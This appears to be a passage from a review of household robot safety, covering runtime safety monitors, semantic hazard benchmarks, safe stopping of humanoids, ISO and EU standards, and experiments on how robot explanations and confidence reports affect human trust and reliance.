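1. Predict the state that the proposed command would lead to.
2. Simulate the safe controller taking over from there.
3. Allow the command only if the safe controller would stay within the limits throughout and end in a state where it can remain safe.
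4. Otherwise, give control to the safe controller now.

Suppose the robot drives at 1.0 m/s, the switch takes 0.1 seconds to have an effect, and the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. The robot travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.25 metres during it, so the monitor must switch at least 0.35 metres before the edge of the safe area. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the distance is 0.6 metres, and a robot set up for a dry floor will slide out of the safe area. Engineers can prevent this by setting the switching point for a wet floor, but the monitor will then override safe commands when the floor is dry.

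*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path along a pavement. Before deployment, software divides the possible sideways and heading errors into small cells. For each range of path curvature, it finds the region of cells from which the safe controller is certain to bring the robot back without crossing the one-metre limit. While driving, the robot works out which curvatures it may meet during a recovery and switches to the safe controller if its predicted position is outside even one of the matching regions. It can therefore drive less cautiously on a straight path than on a tight bend.

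The robot can also have several safe controllers, such as a slow one and a fast one, and may continue as long as at least one of them could recover. It returns control to the learned policy only when it is well inside a smaller stable region, so that it doesn't keep switching controllers at the boundary. Jäger and colleagues report that this setup kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and protected a controller trained by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

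They chose Simplex partly because barrier filters may find no solution when constraints conflict and can jitter near the edge of the safe set, which wears out motors. But their problem has only two state variables and an obvious safe behaviour, which is to steer back to the path. A two-armed robot lifting a pan of soup has dozens of variables, and nobody has an equally simple controller that could finish the lift or put the pan down from any position.

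### What geometry leaves out

A robot can move slowly along a clear path, keep every distance-based safety function $h$ positive, and still put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. To prevent this, it needs a rule that connects the bowl's material with the stove's temperature. It also needs to know both, and a camera may not show that the stove is hot.

Researchers call this kind of protection *semantic safety*, because it depends on what things are as well as where they are. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether a model can recognise such dangers. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's scenarios come from real scenes and hospital injury reports. The benchmark's developers also used software to write rules of conduct for robots from this material. With the best rules, a model's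 judgements agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases. ASIMOV-2.0, released with Gemini Robotics 1.5 later in 2025, added videos and questions about physical limits, such as how much a robot can lift.

These tests measure judgement rather than movement. A model may correctly answer that the bowl will melt, but the policy it directs may still put the bowl on the stove, because policies don't reliably do what the accompanying text describes. An agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

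Some filters try to set limits on movement according to the meaning of objects and situations. Tsai and colleagues describe one that constrained an arm differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. It also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. Another filter, CORE, worked out rules for a four-legged robot from camera images. In 30 trials, its remaining failures all came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

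*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that learn to enforce a rule given in words. The filters reduced collisions whether they received exact object positions or camera images. But those given exact positions completed more tasks, and with images, collisions stayed high in the grabbing and wiping tasks.

### Protection through a whole interaction

Tsai and colleagues argue that even when each of these checks works, together they don't make a robot safe in a home. In their main example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can pull the pitcher off the table while staying well clear of it, so a rule about the distance between arm and pitcher would not detect the problem.

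Whether an action is safe can also depend on past events. Suppose a robot wipes up paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and is later asked to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the robot's task record may list the rinse as done. Tsai and colleagues want a ban on using the cloth to remain until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. A symbolic planner can express such a rule over a whole plan, but the rule won't help if the planner deletes the fact that the cloth was used on paint when the task changes.

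Tsai and colleagues propose that a named protection, such as "don't spill the drink on anyone", should hold from the request to the final physical result, including when the robot refuses, switches tasks or gives up. At every moment, the active rules must still match the situation and the robot must still have a way to obey them. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink but sets it down away from people has failed at the task and kept the protection. Tsai and colleagues call this safe non-completion.

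Evaluators can test the proposal with pairs of trials that differ only in a detail the robot could easily miss. They could keep the lamp and pitcher in place and change only whether the cord is caught, or show the same cloth after a finished and an unfinished rinse. A robot that behaves identically in both trials has not accounted for the danger, even if it breaks nothing in the easier one.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and its household examples are hypothetical. It also assumes that the policy can't bypass the safety mechanism and that the robot has enough information and time to act safely, which are large assumptions in a home. Its strongest argument is that many existing safeguards, such as a planner's checks, depend on a description of the scene that an interruption can make wrong.

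### Stopping without causing harm

Every method described so far needs a safe state to fall back on, and for many robots that state is standing still. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brakes the same way but keeps the power on.

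Cutting the power usually stops a fixed industrial arm, because springs close its brakes when the current stops. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, and it may hit a toddler or a glass door. If the centre of mass of a 30-kilogram robot falls by 0.7 metres, it releases about 200 joules, roughly the same as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from two metres.

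Leaving a robot's power on after a fault isn't always safer than cutting it. A column in Mint describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, fell on its back and kept thrashing. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. The column calls for a hardware switch that cuts power to the actuators without needing Wi-Fi or a response from the robot. Such a switch would have helped once the robot was on the floor, but pressing it while the robot was standing would have made the robot fall.

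A humanoid needs a controlled way down, such as kneeling or sitting, before the power goes off. This is a Simplex arrangement with a kneeling routine as the safe controller, and the robot has to start kneeling while it still has enough balance to finish. Kneeling also requires working motors, sensors and computing, so a fault in any of these may remove the fallback just when it is needed. Wheels or a wide base avoid much of the problem, but the robot loses the ability to climb stairs.

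A robot's load also affects how it should stop. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm holding a container of water stopped in 0.73 seconds without taking the liquid into account. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller modelled the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. The extra 0.14 seconds is worth accepting if the water is hot, but at 1 m/s it could add up to 14 centimetres to the stopping distance. The filter or monitor needs information about the load early enough to allow for that distance.

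### What the safety standards cover

No single published standard fits a humanoid that works in a home. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part on the robot and another on the applications and cells built around it. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, replacing those of 2011 and incorporating guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. The standard suits places where an engineer designs the installation and assesses its risks in advance, whereas families rearrange their furniture without such an assessment.

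ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. It considers hazards to people and, where relevant, to pets and property, during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO published the standard in 2014, confirmed it without changes in 2020, and by 2025 was revising it to cover service robots in general.

ISO 25785-1, which was still a draft in 2025, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, a short summary of a Forbes article, Koetsier (2026) judged in October 2026 that standards for humanoids working without fences were far from ready, although companies expected to deploy such robots within 18 months. Even when ISO 25785-1 is complete, it will cover only industrial robots, so a maker of household humanoids could borrow its requirements for falls and stopping but could not simply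 claim to comply.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards, cybersecurity or social questions.

The standards also say how dependable a safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, has to be. ISO 13849-1 defines five *performance levels* by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

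| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 10 million to 100 million |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d, while the 2025 edition sets requirements for each function. A safety function at level d averages less than one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation. Engineers calculate this rate from component failure rates, the amount of duplication and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, because demonstrating it by running the robot would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

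That calculation works for hardware faults such as a stuck relay or a failed sensor. It is of little use for a neural network that fails to see a glass door even though its hardware is working perfectly. A learned hazard detector that caused one dangerous contact in 1,000 hours would be far better than anything in the SafeLIBERO tests, but its rate would still be 1,000 times too high for level d. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to base the essential safety functions on simple sensors and verified software, and to let learned perception make the robot more cautious but never less.

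### How EU law will treat learned safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, gives manufacturers another reason to keep the two apart. It replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 and requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to machines with such systems built in, but the requirement covers only those systems. Manufacturers can't avoid the independent assessment by following a harmonised standard and certifying the product themselves.

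Whether the strict procedure applies depends on what the learned part does. If a VLA chooses the movements and a conventional, verified system enforces speed and distance limits, the VLA arguably doesn't ensure safety, so the procedure may not apply to it. If the filter relies on a neural network to locate people, that network performs part of the safety function. The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the customer's home, but lawyers can argue about whether it covers one that the developer trains once and then freezes.

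Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also stay within a "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. A factory robot that loads one machine can easily meet the first requirement. A general-purpose household robot is attractive because its owner can ask for jobs that its maker never listed, so the maker will have to set limits on those jobs or restrict what the robot accepts. These rules may not apply to some home robots, because the regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. It is not yet settled whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes counts as a household appliance.

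## How explanations change people's trust in a robot

Filters and safe stops limit the damage a robot can do, but people still decide which jobs to give it and when to step in. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) use *misuse* for relying on automation inappropriately and *disuse* for rejecting automation that would have helped. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits.

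### Trust that matches what the robot can do

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People usually rely on a robot they trust, but an owner may trust their kitchen robot and still wash a single mug by hand because it's quicker. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to watch what people do to measure reliance.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the robot's capability. *Overtrust* exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. To calibrate their trust, people must also notice differences in capability. A family's trust has what Lee and See call poor *resolution* if they are equally happy to use a robot that folds 50% of towels correctly and one that folds 95%. Their trust has good *specificity* if they trust the robot with towels but not with wine glasses, and trust it less in poor light.

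Raising trust is therefore not a success in itself. An explanation does harm if it makes an owner more willing to hand the good glasses to a robot that breaks one glass in five. But a trusting person isn't necessarily careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

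### Following a robot through smoke

In 2016 a Georgia Tech team staged a fire to test whether people would stop following a robot that had already made mistakes (Robinette, Li and colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the method. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, didn't know the experiment's real purpose. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

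The volunteers then closed the door and completed a survey while artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly. Across every version of the experiment, 37 of the 42 people followed it, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). But 13 people is a small sample, so as many as one in five might refuse to follow the robot in a repeat of the experiment.

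Heading for the back exit wasn't obviously a mistake either. Gizmodo suggested that the volunteers may have assumed the robot was programmed to choose the best exit, for instance because the fire was near the main door. A smaller test gives clearer evidence of overtrust: the robot directed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

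The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several limits the experimenters saw in their staged emergency. The volunteers may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do.

Members of the same group had found nearly the opposite in an online simulation. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), 71% of participants followed a guide robot in an emergency if it had earlier taken a direct route, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour. Smoke, time pressure and a physical robot may each have contributed to the difference, and neither experiment involved a real fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022)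 proposes virtual reality as a compromise because realistic emergencies are hard to stage.

The robot in the smoke gave no reasons, so people can overtrust a robot before it has explained anything. An explanation may then increase or reduce that trust.

### What a truthful answer requires

Explanations answer different questions, and a robot can answer each one truthfully only if its software holds the right information.

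| Question | Possible answer | What the robot must hold |
|---|---|---|
| What will you do? | "Take the mug to the sink, then come back for the plates." | A plan that its movements follow |
| Why this and not that? | "The shorter route crosses the wet floor." | A causal model that can predict what the alternative would lead to |
| Why did you fail? | "I couldn't find the milk because a box is hiding it." | A log of actions and readings, and a way to diagnose the cause |
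| How sure are you? | "I manage this about seven times in ten." | An estimate that agrees with past results |

A robot with a symbolic planner can read out its next steps, but a VLA that outputs only movements has no such list.

Explaining why a robot chose one action over another requires comparing the two. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, describe earlier work that turns the user's question into a constraint on the planner. If the owner asks why the robot didn't take the direct route to the sofa, the software adds the requirement to go that way and plans again. The new plan may break a rule, such as staying off the wet floor, or it may be longer, and either result explains the robot's choice. If the new plan is just as good, the robot had no particular reason for its choice. Each of these answers is truthful to the extent that the planner's model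 is correct.

A log often records what failed but not why. If the robot's object detector finds no milk carton, the carton may be absent or something may be hiding it. These two causes require different help, and the robot needs a diagnosis to tell them apart.

*DreamLedger*, a system that Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DreamLedger*, built for robots that act on predictions, keeps a record from which software can answer the last question in the table. When a planner relies on a prediction, such as where a pushed object will end up, the system stores the prediction and later checks it against the camera. If $N$ earlier predictions under comparable conditions have been checked and $S$ of them came true, the agreement rate is

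$$q = \frac{S}{N}$$

The software uses a set of conditions only if $N$ is at least 25, and otherwise uses a broader one. It usually combines $q$ with other signals and can express the result as one of five verbal grades. On a real arm, the team could replay all 1,062 times the robot had used a prediction, with the evidence available at the time. In simulated manipulation, refusing predictions with poor records reduced failures per prediction by 4.8 percentage points compared with refusing the same number at random. The record covers only what the robot has done, so its estimate for an unfamiliar kitchen would depend on how similar that kitchen is to the settings in the record.

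### Explanations composed afterwards

Software can also write a plausible explanation without using the decision process. Das and colleagues discuss an earlier method that learned to justify an agent's actions from explanations that non-experts had written. Such a justification can sound natural, but it doesn't reveal how the agent decided, and it can't distinguish failures that look alike. For example, a robot that stands motionless in front of a milk carton may be unable to reach it, see it, or tell it apart from the carton behind.

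Explanations written afterwards can be accurate if the software that writes them receives the right information. Das and colleagues trained a network to turn a robot's state into a sentence, using inputs that include distances and whether each action succeeded or failed. This gives the network more information than an onlooker has. In a new office setting, versions of the network produced the right sentence about 82% of the time on average. They often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. An owner who wrongly believed that an object was too far away would move it closer to the robot instead of clearing the space around it.

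The embodied chain of thought that a vision-language-action (VLA) model generates before acting is not necessarily a record of how it chose the action, since changing the text may leave the robot's movement almost unchanged.

### Explanations that help people fix a fault

Das and colleagues also tested whether explanations help non-roboticists rescue a stuck robot. They recruited 80 people online and removed ten who needed no help. The other 70 watched a simulated robot try to move objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Six faults could stop it, including a hidden object and a navigation error.

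Each participant first diagnosed six failures without any explanation. For the next twelve, one group still received no explanation. The other groups were told which action had failed, and some were also told the reason, the last successful action, or both. For example, the fullest explanation of one failure was that the robot had finished scanning but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view.

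People who learned why an action had failed improved more at identifying the cause than people who received no explanation or learned only which action had failed. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who received no explanation. Information about the last successful action helped too. The fullest explanations were especially useful for internal faults, which people can't see by looking at the scene.

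In a second study, 41 people diagnosed failures in the office. Some received explanations generated by the trained network, some received explanations written by the researchers, and the rest received none. The network's explanations clearly helped people identify causes, but the evidence that they helped people choose a remedy was weaker (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations worked as well as the written ones, but with 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. They had also used the same office scenes to pick the best of ten trained networks, so the chosen network would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

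These studies measured whether people knew what was wrong and what to do, which is useful to an owner. They didn't measure whether anyone could carry out the repair, or what happened when the network's explanation was wrong.

### Robots that report their own competence

An explanation can also help before a failure by indicating when the robot is likely to struggle. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes *factorized machine self-confidence*, in which a robot derives several scores from the components that make its decisions. The scores cover its interpretation of the task, the quality and validity of its models, the outcome it expects, and its past experience.

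Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested the score for expected outcome with 155 people online. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters that would end the task and debris that could knock the robot off course. They could steer the robot, let it drive itself, or abort. Before each task, the robot's software simulated the journey 100 times, weighed the good outcomes against the bad ones, and converted the result into a statement such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The same people also did tasks without receiving a report.

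When people had the reports, significantly fewer tasks ended in a crater, and people aborted more often. Aborting was a sensible response to a warning, because the payment scheme deducted three points for an abort and five for a failure. People's ratings of the robot's capability and reliability didn't rise significantly, and depended much more on how well it drove. The reports therefore improved people's decisions without noticeably increasing their trust, which is what calibration would sometimes require.

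The analysis of failures leaves out the people who received random reports, so it can't show whether accurate reports helped more than a random reminder that the robot might fail. It also treats 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises another simulated study, in which people supervised a delivery robot. Those who received two kinds of confidence report completed more deliveries on average than other groups and said they trusted the robot slightly more.

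Both studies took place in simple artificial worlds. A robot that predicts its success by simulation can't account for anything its simulator leaves out. If the simulator has no wet floors, the robot will report high confidence in front of a puddle. Reports based on past results may include few results from similar rooms. An alarm threshold can limit false alarms without giving the robot's chance of success, so it can't replace either kind of report.

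### Apologies, promises and second chances

Trust often falls quickly after an error. In the online simulation by Robinette and colleagues, 66% of people said they had trusted the robot in the emergency if it had earlier taken the direct route, compared with 21% if it had taken the detour.

The team used the simulation mainly to compare ways of regaining trust. The analysis covered 319 people in eight groups. In all but one group, the robot led people to a meeting room by a roundabout route. In some groups, it then apologised or promised to do better, either straight after arriving or when the emergency began. In another group, it told people during the emergency that its exit was closer.

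An apology or promise straight after the error didn't significantly increase the share of people who later followed the robot. All three messages did when given during the emergency, raising the share to about the level of a robot that had made no error. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait until the next decision before addressing its mistake. The evidence for this is clearer for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies didn't differ significantly. The team excluded people who couldn't recall the robot's message, so the effect may be smaller on people who pay less attention.

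The messages did not change the robot's guidance. People accepted the claim that the robot's exit was closer without checking, although the marked exit was about as close. This was harmless because the robot did lead them out. A household robot that promises to hold the next glass more carefully, but runs the same policy as before, would regain trust it hasn't earned. Trust repair is justified when something has changed, for example when someone has cleaned the camera or the robot has moved to an easier task.

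### What people like and what helps them

Language models make it easy to produce fluent explanations, and people who like the explanations tend to trust the robot. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation, some covering only obstacles and others also covering navigation. Across participants, satisfaction with the explanations correlated with trust in the robot at 0.949.

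This result is weak evidence that better explanations cause trust. The same people gave both ratings, so a good overall impression of the robot could have raised both. People may also have liked the explanations because they already trusted the robot. A correlation between two questionnaires doesn't show that anyone relied on the robot more, or that relying on it would have been wise.

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured trust and task results separately. People worked alone in a room with Misty-II, a small social robot, on two puzzles about a missing machine. One version of the robot answered questions and otherwise said little. The other detected signs of frustration, offered encouragement and suggested ways to continue. Neither version had a hidden human operator.

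People trusted the responsive robot significantly more when the two could communicate well enough, but overall puzzle accuracy didn't reliably differ between the two versions of the robot. The study tested a style of conversation rather than explanations, and dropouts prevented fully random assignment. It was a pilot with a modest sample, so it could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. It still shows that a pleasant manner can be associated with higher trust while measured results stay about the same.

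Longer explanations also have drawbacks. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that wordy explanations from language models can disrupt an interaction, especially in a group, and recommends combining speech with gestures. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested explanations in another simulated emergency. A long explanation of what the robot knew persuaded no more people than a single sentence did, and it added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

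### Relying on a robot when it is wrong

The most serious objection to explanations is that fluent ones can make people rely on a robot more without making it more reliable. Nayyar and colleagues' main experiment supports this. Before the emergency, their simulated robot led people on a figure-of-eight detour. During the emergency, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other, towards an equally distant exit.

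| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Asked people to follow | 22% |
| Added "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Added "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Added "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Citing the closest exit as the reason nearly quadrupled the share of people who followed the robot, although its exit had no advantage. Nayyar and colleagues also suggest that empty reasons increase following, but their data don't establish this. The increase from 12% to 25% wasn't statistically significant, and adding "because I am a robot" raised the share by only three percentage points over simply asking. The group without a message also came from an earlier experiment, so it may have differed in other ways.

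More reliance isn't always bad. Suppose the robot's advice is right with probability $p$, and a person who ignores it chooses correctly with probability $c$, whether the advice was right or wrong. If an explanation makes people follow the advice in an extra share $\delta$ of cases, regardless of whether it is right, their success rate changes by

$$\delta\,(p - c)$$

The important question is whether an explanation helps people distinguish a robot's good advice from its bad advice. If the robot is right 60% of the time and the person 90%, increasing the person's reliance on the robot by 20 percentage points lowers success by 6 points. If the robot is right 95% of the time, the same increase raises success by 1 point. An explanation that reduced reliance on the less accurate robot by 20 points only when it was wrong would raise success by about 7 points.

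To test whether explanations help people rely on a system only when it is right, experimenters have to include wrong advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, so an explanation by itself didn't help them rely on the model only when it was right.

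That experiment used a text assistant, and there is less evidence for robots. Nayyar and colleagues varied the explanation, but following their robot wasn't a mistake. The dark-room test involved dangerous guidance, but it included no explanation and only six people. An owner watching a robot can sometimes see an error that a reader of text would miss, such as a hand closing beside the mug, but may have only seconds to react. The objection is well supported for language models and plausible for robots, but these experiments don't measure how large the effect would be in a home.

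### Explanations that expose limits

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A robot's equivalent of a source might be the camera image with the chosen mug outlined, or the log entry showing what the gripper measured. An owner could then see from the image that the robot had chosen the wrong mug.

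If a robot writes that it is holding a mug while its force sensor registers nothing, the contradiction is a useful warning. A language model that turns the robot's statements and sensor readings into a smooth account may remove that warning. Training a model to keep its reasons consistent could have the same effect if the model learns to produce matching text without improving its decisions.

Confidence reports show a robot's limits more directly, and the results from Conlon and colleagues suggest that people act on them. Drawing a similar lesson from the smoke experiment, Robinette told R&D World that robots need to recognise their own errors and tell people when not to trust them. A robot that has just taken a wrong turn could direct people to the marked exit instead of asking them to follow the robot. This would work only for errors that the robot detects.

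The IEEE, an international engineering association, has tried to make such requirements testable. Its standard IEEE 7001 defines transparency as giving honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the recipient. The standard sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, the lower levels cover manuals and interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask the robot to explain what it has just done, and at level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user.

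These levels let a buyer specify what a robot must provide and let an assessor check whether it does. But checking that a robot answers is much easier than checking that the answer is true, and a level doesn't measure how the answer affects people's reliance on the robot. To test both the answer's accuracy and its effect on reliance, an assessor could hide the milk carton behind a box in some trials and disable the gripper in others, then record whether the robot names the right cause and whether its owner gives the right help.
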